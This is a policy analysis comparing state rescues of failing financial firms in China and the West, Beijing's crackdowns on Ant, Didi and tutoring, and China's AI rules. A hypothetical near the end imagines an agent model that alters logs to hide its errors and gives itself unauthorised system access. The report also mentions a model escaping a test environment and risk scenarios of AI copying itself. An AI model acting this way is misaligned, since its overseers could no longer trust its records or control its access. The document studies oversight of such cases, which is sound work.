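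A Western state can take a long time to exit a rescue. The US Treasury sold its last AIG shares in December 2012, after four years, and Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac were still in conservatorship in 2025, after 17. China's insurance rescue fund has owned almost all of Anbang and then Dajia since 2018, longer than the Treasury held AIG but not as long as the conservatorships have lasted. The fund has been trying to sell since 2021, so a lack of buyers explains its continued ownership better than a wish to keep control. At Silicon Valley Bank and Credit Suisse, the authorities found a buyer within days or weeks.

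The two sides differ most in punishment. Chinese courts imposed long prison sentences and, in Huarong's case, a death sentence. The known consequences at the two Western banks involve jobs and money. The FDIC is suing 17 former executives and directors of Silicon Valley Bank, including former chief executive Gregory Becker, for billions of dollars. Bloomberg Law's *Ex-SVB Executives Must Face FDIC Lawsuit Over Bank's Failure* (2025) reports that a judge allowed the suit to proceed in October 2025. *Bonuses for Former CS Executives Were Rightly Cut* (2026) describes how the Swiss finance ministry cancelled or cut bonuses for the top three levels of management at Credit Suisse.

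The conduct in these cases differed. Silicon Valley Bank's managers bought safe bonds and ignored the risk of higher interest rates. Wu Xiaohui committed fraud, and Xiao Jianhua's companies looted Baoshang. A Western court might well have jailed people for the fraud and looting, though probably not for life, and no Swiss court would have sentenced Lai Xiaomin to death.

The money also serves a different purpose. If the FDIC wins a lawsuit, the proceeds help pay for the failure. Most of the penalties on Chinese firms are fines, which normally go to the state while other creditors are still waiting to be paid. According to Zheng and colleagues, Article 89 of China's draft Financial Law would put victims' compensation ahead of fines throughout the financial sector when a wrongdoer cannot pay both. That rule now applies only to securities cases.

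The public also learned more, and sooner, from the Western authorities. The FDIC published the terms of its sale and an estimate of its loss on the day of the announcement. Baoshang's lenders learned much of what they would receive by reading anonymous sources in Caixin, and the size of the shortfall became public only the following year. Evergrande did not publish its 2021 accounts until July 2023. Lawsuits bring out more information. In the Swiss AT1 case, each complainant has a right to be heard on every other party's submissions and evidence, including FINMA's. The San Jose judge heard evidence for 12 days and explained in 206 pages how the bank's managers had gone wrong.

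Court review is a real difference, but it protects investors less than one might expect. In both systems, officials act first and judges review their decisions later. The Swiss ruling came two and a half years after the merger, and no court can now separate Credit Suisse from UBS. Governments also usually win. Besides the two Swiss judgments in the government's favour, *CS-Übernahme* (Frank 2026) reports that a New York appeals court rejected a bondholders' suit against Switzerland in July 2026. In 2015 an American judge found that the government had taken its stake in AIG illegally, but awarded the former shareholders nothing because the company would have gone bankrupt without help. An appeals court later ruled that they had no right to sue over the stake.

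Still, the possibility of losing in court puts pressure on Western regulators. FINMA has spent years defending an order it issued in one weekend, and regulators who watched this will probably write clearer contracts and laws. Chinese officials face much less of this pressure. The courts that dealt with Baoshang and Evergrande's main company were there to liquidate them and had not been asked whether officials had acted lawfully. Zheng and colleagues describe the draft law's pause on lawsuits as a way to stop legal procedures from hindering a timely rescue. The court that did most to challenge an Evergrande plan was in Hong Kong, which has a different legal system.

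### Distrust or social stability?

The best-known explanation for the harsh treatment of Chinese owners comes from Meg Rithmire, a political scientist at Harvard Business School. She argues that the open conflicts of recent years have exposed the limits of the Party's arrangement with China's capitalists, according to *Unfaithful Friends*, Georgetown University's announcement of one of her talks. Scholars used to think that the Party had successfully co-opted these capitalists, who got rich and supported growth without posing a political threat.

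Rithmire's book *Precarious Ties* (2023) uses two models to compare China with Malaysia and with Indonesia under Suharto. In Georgetown University's summary, "mutual alignment" means that the regime arranges its institutions so that business people profit from investing in growth and development. "Mutual endangerment" means that political and business elites are entangled in corrupt dealings, and each side could ruin the other by exposing them. Neither side trusts the other, but both have a reason to continue the relationship. According to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, Rithmire places China close to Indonesia, where business people protected themselves by involving officials in their illegal dealings and by moving assets abroad.

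In a 2021 paper, Rithmire and Chen apply the idea to a type of large private group that they consider more like a mafia than a normal company. These groups make their money by plunder and hide their assets and debts. Anbang and Tomorrow fit this description well. The inspectors who took bribes from Baoshang could not have reported the bank without exposing themselves.

Mutual endangerment can therefore explain both the long delays and the sudden force that follows. Local officials protect a corrupt firm because they would fall with it. When the central authorities act, they detain the owner first, since he knows where the money went and could still move it or warn his allies. They also would not want to negotiate the firm's future with him, the way American officials might with a bank's board.

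The theory is weaker outside these two cases. Lai received the harshest sentence, but he was a Party secretary at a firm that the Ministry of Finance controlled, so distrust of private business cannot be the reason. If officials distrusted Hui Ka Yan, it is odd that they let him chair Evergrande's risk committee and then sign its accounts. Shareholders also lost everything at Silicon Valley Bank, where there was no mafia-like system. The theory also explains little about which creditors get paid.

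Social stability is a more natural explanation for that. In a footnote, Liu and colleagues note that China has rescued even tiny community banks and credit unions, which could hardly have caused a financial crisis. They suggest that the authorities did so partly to preserve social harmony and partly because the banks had earlier cooperated with government policies. The concern for social harmony also fits what happened to households in the larger cases. Anbang's savers, Baoshang's depositors and Evergrande's home buyers were numerous and might have protested, while Evergrande's offshore bondholders were few and mostly abroad.

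The second, less flattering reason is that paying the creditors can help a local government avoid awkward questions. If it pressed a bank to lend to its favoured projects, some of the bad loans are its fault. This would be a mild form of mutual endangerment, with the official rather than the owner as the main beneficiary.

The desire for stability does not explain everything either. The depositors who protested in Henan in 2022 still had to wait for their money, which is hard to explain if avoiding unrest is the top priority. Jinzhou's lenders were mostly other financial institutions, which were unlikely to cause unrest. Officials protected them because they feared for other small banks, as American officials did when they protected depositors at Silicon Valley Bank. Protecting households is also common in democracies, where governments worry about voters.

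The Party's distrust of private owners better explains what happens to the people in charge, while the state's concern for stability better explains why ordinary customers come first. The two explanations lead to different predictions about a large private firm with honest accounts, no corrupt ties to officials and millions of customers. If the state mainly wants stability, it would keep the service running and might well leave the owner in place, but if the Party distrusts private owners in general, it would remove the owner anyway. None of the five firms in the table had honest accounts, so they cannot show which prediction is right.

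## Ant Group, Didi and the state's powers over AI developers

Most of the firms in the earlier cases got into trouble because they could not pay their debts, but a dangerous AI developer might have plenty of money. The solvent technology companies that Beijing judged dangerous between 2020 and 2023 are closer precedents. Officials restructured the payments company Ant Group and stopped the ride-hailing company Didi from signing up new users, but both kept serving their existing customers. In the same period, the Party shut down most of the private tutoring industry within months. Officials could use many of the same tools on AI developers today, along with some newer ones, but they do not appear to have legal power to take over an AI company.

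### Ant Group

Ant is an affiliate of the e-commerce group Alibaba and runs Alipay, a payment app that had about a billion users in 2020. It earned 21.9 billion yuan in the first half of that year. Almost 40 percent of its revenue came from arranging small loans to consumers and businesses.

By June 2020 borrowers owed about 2.15 trillion yuan on these loans. According to Ant's prospectus, about 98 percent of that money came from partner banks or from investors who had bought the loans as securities. If borrowers failed to repay 5 yuan out of every 100 and the lenders shared losses in proportion to their funding, Ant would lose 0.10 yuan and the banks and investors would lose 4.90, even though Ant earned fees on nearly the whole 100. Ant therefore had a much stronger reason to arrange more loans than to worry about repayment. It argued that its data on borrowers made the loans safe.

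On 24 October 2020 Ant's founder, Jack Ma, told a Shanghai conference attended by senior officials that Chinese banks had a "pawnshop" mentality. On 2 November four regulators summoned him. Draft rules published that day would have made online lenders fund at least 30 percent of each loan they made jointly with a bank. This would have raised Ant's loss in the example above from 0.10 yuan to 1.50 yuan. On 3 November the Shanghai stock exchange suspended Ant's listing, two days before trading was due to start. The listing in Shanghai and Hong Kong would have raised about $34 billion, more than any previous listing.

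The regulators then made Ant reorganise. Under a plan announced in April 2021, Ant would apply to become a financial holding company, which would put the whole group under the PBOC's supervision. It also moved its consumer lending into a licensed company with its own capital. Ant owned half of this lender when it opened in June 2021, and a company owned by the city of Hangzhou later took 10 percent. Ant also planned a credit-data joint venture in which it and a state-owned group from Zhejiang province would each hold 35 percent.

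In January 2023 Ant announced that Ma would give up control, and his share of the votes fell from 53.46 to 6.2 percent. Ant presented this as its own decision, though regulators probably had some influence on it. That July regulators fined Ant and its subsidiaries 7.12 billion yuan and declared that the company had fixed most of its problems. Ant offered to buy back shares at a price that valued the company at 567 billion yuan, a little over a quarter of its value at the planned listing.

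Alipay kept operating throughout. Ant's shareholders lost a great deal on paper but, unlike Anbang's private owners, kept their shares. Ma spent long periods out of public view, but prosecutors never charged him, and in February 2025 he attended Xi Jinping's meeting with entrepreneurs.

### Didi

Didi had about 377 million users a year in China and 13 million drivers when it sold shares in New York on 30 June 2021, raising $4.4 billion. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates the internet, had reportedly urged it to wait and check its data security first. Two days after the listing, the CAC opened a security review and barred Didi from registering new users. On 4 July it ordered app stores to remove the app.

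Anyone who already had the app could still book a ride. The order therefore punished Didi without immediately stranding its passengers or putting its drivers out of work. It also reduced the country's dependence on Didi over time, because new customers had to go to rivals. Later that month, officials from seven agencies, including the police and the Ministry of State Security, went to Didi's offices to carry out the review. They inspected the company but did not replace its managers.

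Didi left the New York exchange in June 2022. Its shares had sold for $14 at the listing and were worth a little over $2 by then. In July the CAC fined the company 8.026 billion yuan, about 4.6 percent of its 2021 revenue, for illegally collecting and handling personal data. It also fined Didi's chief executive and its president 1 million yuan each. In January 2023 the regulator let Didi register new users again, ending a ban that had lasted a year and a half.

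The CAC said that Didi's handling of data had also endangered national security, but it kept the details secret. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the danger justified the penalty or whether officials mainly wanted to punish Didi for listing abroad against their advice. The two motives are also hard to separate in Ant's case, because the authorities had known about its lending model for years before Ma's speech.

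### The ban on profit-making tutoring

On 24 July 2021, three weeks after Didi disappeared from the app stores, the central offices of the Party and the State Council published rules on tutoring. Companies that taught school subjects to children in the nine years of compulsory education had to become non-profits. They could not raise money on the stock market or accept foreign capital, and they could not teach these subjects at weekends or during school holidays.

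The tutoring industry had been worth around $100 billion. By February 2022 the number of centres teaching these subjects in person had fallen 92 percent, from 124,000 to 9,728, according to the Ministry of Education. New Oriental, one of the largest companies, dismissed 60,000 people. It later recovered partly by selling groceries and books through live video. Some tutoring continued illegally in private homes, usually at higher prices.

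The new rules removed these companies' main source of income, and they closed, changed their business or became non-profits without anyone needing to take them over. Parents who had paid in advance often had to fight for refunds, because officials had no fund like the one that protected Anbang's policyholders.

### Why Ant and Didi survived

Popularity can't explain the difference, because tens of millions of families used tutoring and the industry employed far more people than Ant did. The tutoring industry also wasn't insolvent, though some smaller firms had spent parents' advance payments too quickly.

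A better explanation is that officials could remove the danger at Ant and Didi and keep the service, but could not do so at the tutoring companies. Ant could lend with more of its own capital while people went on paying with Alipay. Didi could change how it stored and used data without changing how it matched passengers with drivers. At the tutoring companies, the leadership objected to the service itself, because it thought that competition for extra lessons exhausted children and made raising them so expensive that couples had fewer. Giving these companies more capital would have made that problem worse.

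Whether users had a substitute probably mattered too. Every child in the tutoring centres already attended a school, and the government expanded after-school care to fill part of the gap. Alipay had one large competitor, Tencent's WeChat Pay, but many shops and public services depended on both. The growth of Didi's rivals during the freeze suggests that Didi would have been easier to replace than Alipay, though replacing it would still have taken longer than a weekend.

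Peer-to-peer lending, in which websites matched savers with borrowers, fits this explanation. China had about 5,000 such websites at the industry's peak, many of them fraudulent, and regulators had closed them all by mid-November 2020. Banks could do the useful part of their work, and the websites' main attraction, high returns on unregulated loans, was also the danger. But a few cases can't rule out other explanations. Beijing has long been suspicious of private profit in education, and it may have spared Ant and Didi partly because it wanted Chinese technology companies that could compete with American ones.

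### From lax to harsh and back

The timing of these campaigns is harder to explain by the danger alone. Angela Huyue Zhang, a legal scholar at the University of Southern California, offers an explanation in *High Wire* (2024), her book on Chinese technology regulation. China's top leaders delegate most regulation to agencies and learn about problems late. As long as the leaders emphasise growth, officials have little to gain by restraining a successful company. When a scandal or crisis changes the leaders' minds, every agency wants to show that it has understood and to avoid seeming soft. Several then act at once, usually without considering the combined effect. Investors pull out, growth suffers, and the leaders eventually tell the agencies to ease off.

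Ant's history fits this pattern well. Regulators let its lending expand for years, then stopped the listing within ten days of Ma's speech. In April 2021 the competition regulator fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan. The actions against Didi and the tutoring companies followed that summer. By March 2022 Chinese technology shares had fallen so far that Liu He, the vice premier responsible for the economy, promised more predictable regulation. The 2023 fine effectively ended Ant's case.

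Zhang's account explains when officials act better than it explains which businesses they spare. Tutoring companies later got some relief, but the ban on for-profit lessons in school subjects remained. Didi also doesn't look like a case of officials learning too late, since the CAC had apparently tried to delay the listing.

In a separate article, *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang argues that China's AI rules look strict but mostly help the industry. In her view, they give the public little protection and signal to companies and local governments that Beijing wants the technology to grow. She warns that this leniency could allow a serious accident. Her earlier account implies that the response would be sudden and excessive.

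Beijing has at least planned for the risk. An AI safety framework published under the CAC's guidance in September 2024 includes a scenario in which AI obtains resources, copies itself and competes with humans for control. The 2025 version added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes Xi as saying in July 2026 that AI should "always remain under human control". These documents show that the danger would not surprise the leadership, which weakens the prediction that it would panic. But they don't show that agencies would stop a successful company before an accident.

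### Registration, content rules and safety tests

China has no single AI law. In August 2026 a Foreign Ministry official told a United Nations meeting that the government was accelerating its research into broader legislation. For now, officials rely on rules for particular kinds of service, which they have added as the technology developed. Carr (2026), in *US tech leaders are urgently calling for rules on AI*, points out that these rules already form an extensive system of assessment, filing and technical standards.

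The most important rules for a chatbot are the Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023. A company whose public service could influence opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). By the end of 2024 the CAC had registered 302 services. If a registered service breaks the rules, officials can issue warnings, order corrections and, in serious cases, suspend it. They could also have app stores remove it, as they did with Didi.

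The assessment is mainly about content. Under the technical standard that companies follow, the developer prepares at least 2,000 test questions and tests the model on at least 1,000 of them, and 90 percent of the answers must be acceptable. That threshold may be good enough for political errors or insults, but a model that helped users build a weapon one time in ten would be very dangerous. Separate tests check whether the model refuses questions it should not answer.

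The Interim Measures also exempt companies that develop or use a model without offering it to the public in China. A developer could thus train a hazardous model and use it for its own research before having to register it. Other laws on data, networks and national security would still apply, but none requires a general safety test before internal use.

Regulators have begun to look beyond content. In May 2026 the CAC and other agencies issued guidelines on AI agents, which carry out tasks with much less supervision than chatbots. Under the guidelines, developers should get better at detecting, blocking and reversing improper actions, and users should keep the final decision. The guidelines also list "operational loss of control" as a security risk, according to The Straits Times. China has not proposed placing independent monitors inside AI companies, though its standards let developers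 hire outside assessors.

Chen (2026), in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*, reports that the authorities had started building a common test for AI models. The stated concerns include data leaks and false answers. The industry ministry had earlier drafted measures on ethics reviews for AI research. According to Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, the PBOC and the financial regulator NFRA helped write them, so the officials who take over banks also have some role in AI policy.

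In September 2026 Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, called for the swift creation of a comprehensive system to prevent and control AI risks, according to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026). He presumably thinks the existing rules are inadequate. His examples of dangerous systems were American models from Anthropic and OpenAI, which he warned could threaten China's critical infrastructure. But Chinese models carry similar risks. In August Kimi K3, made by the Beijing company Moonshot, got out of a restricted environment in which British government researchers were testing it.

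### Security reviews and the Manus sale

Security reviews give officials much more power over a company than registration does, because national security is a broad justification and companies can rarely challenge the result. Officials opened such reviews into Didi's data and into the ownership of Manus, a start-up known for an AI agent.

Manus developed its agent in China and moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore in the summer of 2025. That December, the American company Meta announced that it would buy Manus for $2 billion to $2.5 billion. Several Chinese ministries started an investigation within two weeks. According to 荣 (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, an article in the magazine 南风窗, the office that reviews foreign investment prohibited the purchase in April 2026 and ordered the parties to undo it. In August Manus announced that it was independent again.

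The move to Singapore had not taken Manus out of Beijing's reach. Officials could presumably still put pressure on its founders, its remaining connections in China and anyone who wanted to do business there. They blocked the sale but did not choose another buyer or, as far as anyone has reported, send a team to run the company.

The government has since closed some of the gaps that Manus exposed. State Council rules on outbound investment took effect on 1 July 2026. That month, Yang (2026) reported in *China weighs stricter AI and chip export curbs* that officials were also considering measures against foreign purchases of advanced technology start-ups.

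### Golden shares, state investors and the Party

Officials can also influence a company from inside. A "golden share" is a small stake, usually about 1 percent, that gives a state investor special rights such as a seat on the board. In April 2021 a company backed by the CAC's investment fund bought 1 percent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and appointed one of the subsidiary's three directors. ByteDance owns the short-video app Douyin and makes Doubao, one of China's most popular chatbots. A similar investor bought 1 percent of an Alibaba media subsidiary in 2023.

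Such a director sees company documents early and can object to decisions, which is useful to a regulator. With one vote out of three, the director can't replace the management, though a founder might hesitate to ignore their objections. The state's stakes are also in particular subsidiaries, and it acquired the best-known stakes mainly to supervise news and video. It is unclear how much influence they give the state over AI research elsewhere in the same group.

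Ordinary state investors are common in AI. Z.AI, a developer also known as Zhipu, raised money from state-owned companies in several cities in early 2025. One of these companies, Zhuhai Huafa, invested 500 million yuan and was asking banks for more time by late 2026. These investors own minority stakes and have far less control than the Ministry of Finance had over Huarong. Some want a financial return or a local office more than a say in safety. The central government also set up an AI investment fund of about 60 billion yuan in January 2025.

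DeepSeek, whose R1 model made Chinese AI famous in early 2025, grew out of a private hedge fund. *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) cites a report that DeepSeek raised $15 billion in October 2026 from Tencent and the battery maker CATL. Both investors are private companies, so not all of the largest AI developers depend on state money.

The Party has an organisation in most large companies. Its constitution requires one wherever there are at least three Party members, and the Company Law obliges firms to provide the conditions for its work. In a state-owned company, the Party committee discusses major decisions before the board does, but a private company's committee has no formal right to do so. It can pass on information and instructions, but its presence does not guarantee that Beijing will learn about a problem. At Baoshang, the Party secretary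 helped to loot the bank.

Officials have also reportedly restricted the movements of AI staff. In early 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that officials had advised leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers not to visit the United States. *The Information* reported that DeepSeek's parent was holding some employees' passports. The stated concern was that secrets would leak, but limits on travel would also help if officials needed a company's engineers during a crisis. Officials may be able to find a bank's loans just by seizing its account books, but few outsiders could run an AI laboratory without the people who built its systems.

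### The export controls proposed in October 2026

On 16 October 2026 the commerce and science ministries published a draft that would add 40 technologies to China's list of banned and restricted exports. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a Reuters report, says 23 of them involve AI. Exporting restricted technologies requires a licence. Stan and 荣 describe the main proposals for AI as follows.

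| Technology | Banned from export | Restricted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Large models | Those trained on China's "core data" | Those trained on "important data", or that meet any one of three thresholds: 10²⁶ operations in training, 2 trillion parameters, or a place in the global top ten for capability |
| Agents | High-performance agents built mainly for critical infrastructure, defence or core government work | Those that can plan at least 20 steps, coordinate at least 60 agents or use at least 200 outside tools, each with a required level of accuracy |
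| Cybersecurity | AI that generates and alters malicious code | AI that helps to find software flaws |
| Hardware | | AI chip design and fast links for large computing clusters |

荣 lists three Chinese models above the threshold of 2 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model): Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0. The planning threshold requires an agent to complete at least 90 percent of the separate steps in a task. This is less demanding than it sounds, because an agent could meet it while finishing only about 12 percent of 20-step tasks, if each step succeeds 90 percent of the time independently of the others. Many agents already in use could probably meet this threshold.

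The draft has large exemptions. Foreign customers may still use a restricted model through an app, a website or a programming interface. Technology that a developer has already published is also exempt, which covers the open versions of Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max. It also covers DeepSeek's openly released V4-Pro, even though that model has 1.6 trillion parameters and ranks in the top ten. ERNIE 5.0 is closed, so Baidu would need a licence to install it on a foreign customer's own computers. According to AsiaOne, officials had discussed a stricter approach with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI in July, which would have restricted foreign access to the most advanced models, including unreleased ones.

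Companies have had to register exports of the listed technologies since the day of the announcement, while the ministries prepare the final list, the newsletter ChinaTalk explained in October 2026. Registration has not been much of an obstacle so far. On 22 October, six days after the rules appeared, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax, another large developer, had completed registration and could release models openly and operate abroad. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) cites the commerce ministry's assurance that the revision is a routine part of managing trade.

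The controls govern a model's spread beyond China and give officials little power over how a developer uses it at home, but they would matter if a company had to be sold. According to 荣, they cover changes in corporate control that involve foreigners, as well as transfers of technology and licences to use it abroad. Evergrande found a foreign-based buyer for its property manager, but an AI developer with restricted technology would need official permission to sell to such a buyer. The most likely buyers would be Chinese technology groups and state-owned companies.

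The thresholds are also the closest thing in Chinese law to an official list of the most important AI models. But they measure capability and size, while regulators judge a systemically important bank partly by how many other institutions depend on it. A model with few users could rank in the top ten, above an older, smaller model that half the country's banks use for customer service.

### No takeover power for AI firms

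None of the AI rules described above lets officials take over a company. Officials can refuse registration, suspend a service, impose fines and stop a sale. Takeover orders apply only to financial firms, so regulators could take over a technology group's licensed lender, such as Ant's consumer finance company, but not the group's AI laboratory.

China's constitution allows the state to expropriate or requisition private property in the public interest, with compensation, but only in accordance with a law. The law on defence mobilisation allows the requisition of civilian resources, though it is meant for war and serious threats to national security. Using either power against an AI company outside a war would be drastic, and expropriation would need a statute that covers the case.

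The authorities could take control in practice without a specific power, as they did at Evergrande through a working group. But such an arrangement depends on the managers' cooperation, takes longer to organise than a takeover order, and leaves creditors, customers and the courts unsure who is responsible.

### Would an AI incident count as an emergency?

The Emergency Response Law, the other place one might expect to find such a power, has no category for AI. It covers sudden events that cause, or could cause, serious harm to society. The NPC Standing Committee's *Emergency Response Law of the People's Republic of China* (2007) divides these into natural disasters, accidents, public health incidents and social safety incidents. The legislature revised the law in 2024, with effect from 1 November (Wei, 2024, *Emergency Response Law (Revision)*), but kept these four categories.

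If an AI system shut down a power grid, the shutdown would probably qualify as an accident or a social safety incident. It is less clear whether the law would apply if testers discovered that a widely used model was deceiving its operators but had not yet done any damage. The law also covers possible harm, but a hidden flaw that engineers have uncovered gradually is hardly a "sudden" event.

Once officials declare an emergency, the law lets them halt business activities that could make the harm worse and, in a social safety incident, control the supply of electricity to a particular area. They can also requisition equipment and premises, which could include a data centre, but they must return the property afterwards and pay compensation. These powers would let officials switch off an AI service within hours, but not decide who owns or manages the developer once the emergency ends.

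The amendment of the Emergency Response Law on 6 November 2026 did not change this. It altered a few words in Article 29, which deals with planning. The article used to refer to government departments "at county level and above" but now refers only to those at provincial level and above, so county and city departments no longer have to write their own plans for the emergency system. Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) mentions the law as one of 15 that lawmakers amended that day. A State Council decision had made similar changes to other regulations the day before, to reduce paperwork for local officials.

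The government's emergency plans go further than the law. The national plan, revised in February 2025, lists AI safety alongside pandemics and cyberattacks, according to Brian Tse, who heads the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI. That gives agencies a reason to prepare jointly for an AI incident. But a plan is an instruction to officials and can't create legal powers over a private company.

Separate rules, in force since November 2025, require most network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents within four hours and operators of critical infrastructure to report them within one. An AI developer would have to report a major outage or data theft, but it might not have to report that a model behaved dangerously in an internal test if no network was disrupted. Beijing might then learn of the problem only if the developer or one of its employees chose to disclose it.

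## How Beijing would probably treat a dangerous but central AI developer

Beijing has not yet had to choose between stopping a dangerous AI system and protecting the services that depend on it. Any account of what officials would do is therefore inference, based on the takeovers and crackdowns since 2017 and a small literature about AI emergencies and nationalisation. This evidence suggests that officials would restrict the model quickly and take longer to change who controls the company. There is much less evidence about who would eventually own the company.

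### The imagined case

Suppose a private Chinese developer has plenty of cash and honest accounts. Ministries use its model to process applications, banks use it to check payments, and factories use it to schedule machines. The model works as an agent, so it can change records and send instructions without a person approving each step. Engineers at one bank discover that it has been altering logs to hide its mistakes and has given itself access to systems it was not meant to use. No one has been hurt, but the same model runs in hundreds of other organisations, and nobody knows what it has done there.

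The government would be partly responsible for dependence on this scale. According to the Jamestown Foundation (2025), an American research group, the party-state treats the spread of AI through the economy as a source of political legitimacy. In *How China’s AI diffusion plan could backfire*, Singer warns that the same policy could speed up social unrest. Officials who restricted the model would be taking away something they had urged people to adopt.

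Chinese authorities have prepared for such an emergency mostly through plans and guidance. In 2026 Xi Jinping called for early warning and emergency response systems for AI, according to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). The Star's *China’s five-year plan emphasises ‘orderly’ AI development amid global tech volatility* (2026) reports that the current five-year plan calls for managing risk over a system's whole life. A cybersecurity standards committee has also published a response guide for AI providers, with four levels of severity.

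*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) proposes adding tests for dangerous capabilities and suspending access to critically dangerous models, including inside the company. None of the measures it lists concerns who should own or manage the developer. The preparations may not be urgent. According to *AI Safety in China #24*, one major state-affiliated think tank ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because it considered the risk unlikely in the near term.

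The fullest published forecast is The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, an essay from June 2026. It argues that Beijing has so many ways to steer a company that it rarely needs to seize one. A major safety incident could lead to harsher measures, probably starting with tighter licensing, government access to the model, control over computing power and partnerships with state firms. Formal nationalisation would come only if these failed or a firm became "both central and unmanageable". The essay relies on policy documents and hardly at all on past takeovers, so where it agrees with the financial cases, it adds some independent support.

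### Inspection, the founder and a custodian

The table applies the sequence seen at Anbang and Baoshang to the imagined developer.

| Stage | Closest precedent | Support |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Quiet inspection | Tomorrow Holding, 2017 to 2019 | Strong |
| Removal of the founder | Anbang and Tomorrow, 2017; Ant, 2023 | Strong for a travel ban, moderate for loss of control |
| State firm as custodian | China Construction Bank at Baoshang, 2019 | Mostly a guess |
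| Service continued in restricted form | Didi, 2021 | Strong |
| Transfer to a successor | Dajia and Mengshang | A guess |
| Late closure of the old company | Baoshang's shell, 2021 | A guess |

The whole sequence is unlikely even if each step is plausible. If every stage had a 70 percent chance once the previous one had happened, all six would occur only about 12 percent of the time. The steps could also happen in a different order. Restrictions on the model would probably come within days of a serious finding, before anyone had decided what to do about the founder.

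Officials might first hear of the fault from a customer or an employee, because the reporting rules cover disrupted networks better than strange model behaviour. They would have good reason to keep the inspection secret. If every customer switched the model off at once, payments and production lines could stop, much as a bank fails when all its lenders withdraw their money at the same time.

State testers have some experience with AI. According to Zhang and colleagues, a government-affiliated institute evaluated 15 code-writing models from Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen family and found two to be high-risk. Such tests show how a model responds to testers, but inspectors would need customers' logs to learn what this developer's model did inside hundreds of organisations, and the model may have altered those logs.

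The founder would almost certainly lose the freedom to travel. Bloomberg Law's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026) reports that the state planning agency summoned two Manus founders, who lived in Singapore, to Beijing in March 2026. Officials questioned them about foreign-investment rules and then told them they could not leave the country. The next month's order to undo Meta's purchase referred to the Manus "project" instead of a legal entity. The law firm O'Melveny takes this as a sign that officials would look past a company's formal structure.

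Beijing would be less certain to remove the founder. Wu Xiaohui and Xiao Jianhua had plundered their own firms and could still have moved money, whereas an AI founder who reported the fault promptly would be more useful in the laboratory than in detention. But founders often own so much of their companies that new managers could do little against their wishes. According to WireScreen (2026), which traces company ownership, DeepSeek's founder held 81.6 percent of the company in August 2026, and Yang Zhilin held 51.8 percent of Moonshot's Beijing company. Beijing seems most likely to repeat its solution at Ant, where the founder gave up most of his votes and kept his shares. A founder could expect prison if inspectors discovered that he had hidden the fault or bribed someone to ignore it.

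Beijing would find it much harder to choose a custodian for an AI developer than it did for Baoshang Bank. China Construction Bank could take over Baoshang's daily business because it was a bank itself. A state telecoms company could look after an AI developer's servers and contracts, but it would probably struggle to find the fault in the model or train a replacement.

Most people with those skills work for rival developers. WireScreen finds that Tencent has invested in all five of the start-ups known as China's "AI tigers" and Alibaba in three. Both also make advanced models, so either might be able to run the company, but it would learn a competitor's secrets and profit if customers moved to its own product. Officials might put a state firm formally in charge and borrow engineers from several rivals, though no financial takeover has tested such an arrangement.

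The developer's engineers would still matter most, and The Cairo Review warns that a nationalised laboratory could lose its best researchers. A travel ban can keep them in China, but they could still resign or stop taking initiative. Since the law provides no takeover order for AI companies, any custodian would also need the managers' formal consent, as Evergrande's working group did, though few managers would refuse.

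### Restricted service, a successor and closure

Continued service is the stage with the most support. Baoshang's branches stayed open, and existing customers could go on using Alipay and Didi.

Officials have already restricted a popular AI system in this selective way. OpenClaw, an open-source agent, spread rapidly through Chinese technology companies and local governments in early 2026. Zhang and colleagues report that central regulators soon limited its use at state-owned enterprises and government agencies, citing data security. China's computer emergency team warned that the agent could misread an instruction and delete emails or core production data. However, OpenClaw was new, so few ministries probably depended on it.

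The obvious restriction on the imagined model is to require a person's approval before it acts. It could still recommend a payment or draft a permit. Ministries would probably have to stop using it first, since they hold state secrets and officials can order them to stop. Banks and factories might get a deadline for finding a replacement. If an earlier version of the model lacked the fault, the developer could put that version back into service, an option bank regulators have never had.

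A transfer to a successor would be harder. Officials could separate Baoshang's good loans from its bad ones, but they could not separate the safe parts of a model from the dangerous ones, because its behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called weights, that work together. The successor could take the customers, staff and computers, but it would need a different model. It should be able to get one, since other Chinese developers have advanced systems. CNAS (2026), an American think tank, counts at least seven whose systems could pose serious security challenges for the United States.

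The owners would also be in a stronger position than Anbang's, whose capital was largely fake. Shares in a solvent AI developer could be very valuable, and confiscating them would frighten founders and investors Beijing still needs. A negotiated sale to Chinese buyers, some of them state-backed, is therefore more likely than a transfer by decree.

Closure is the hardest stage to predict. Courts liquidated Baoshang and the main Evergrande companies because the firms could not pay their debts. Creditors could not petition on those grounds against a developer with plenty of cash. The owners might dissolve it after selling the business, or customers' claims might bankrupt it years later. It could also continue as a small research company.

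### The American order of June 2026

The nearest real event happened in the United States. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5, a public version of its powerful Mythos model with added safeguards. Three days later, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the Commerce Department sent a letter ordering the company to cut off all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and its restricted counterpart, Mythos 5, including foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone that evening.

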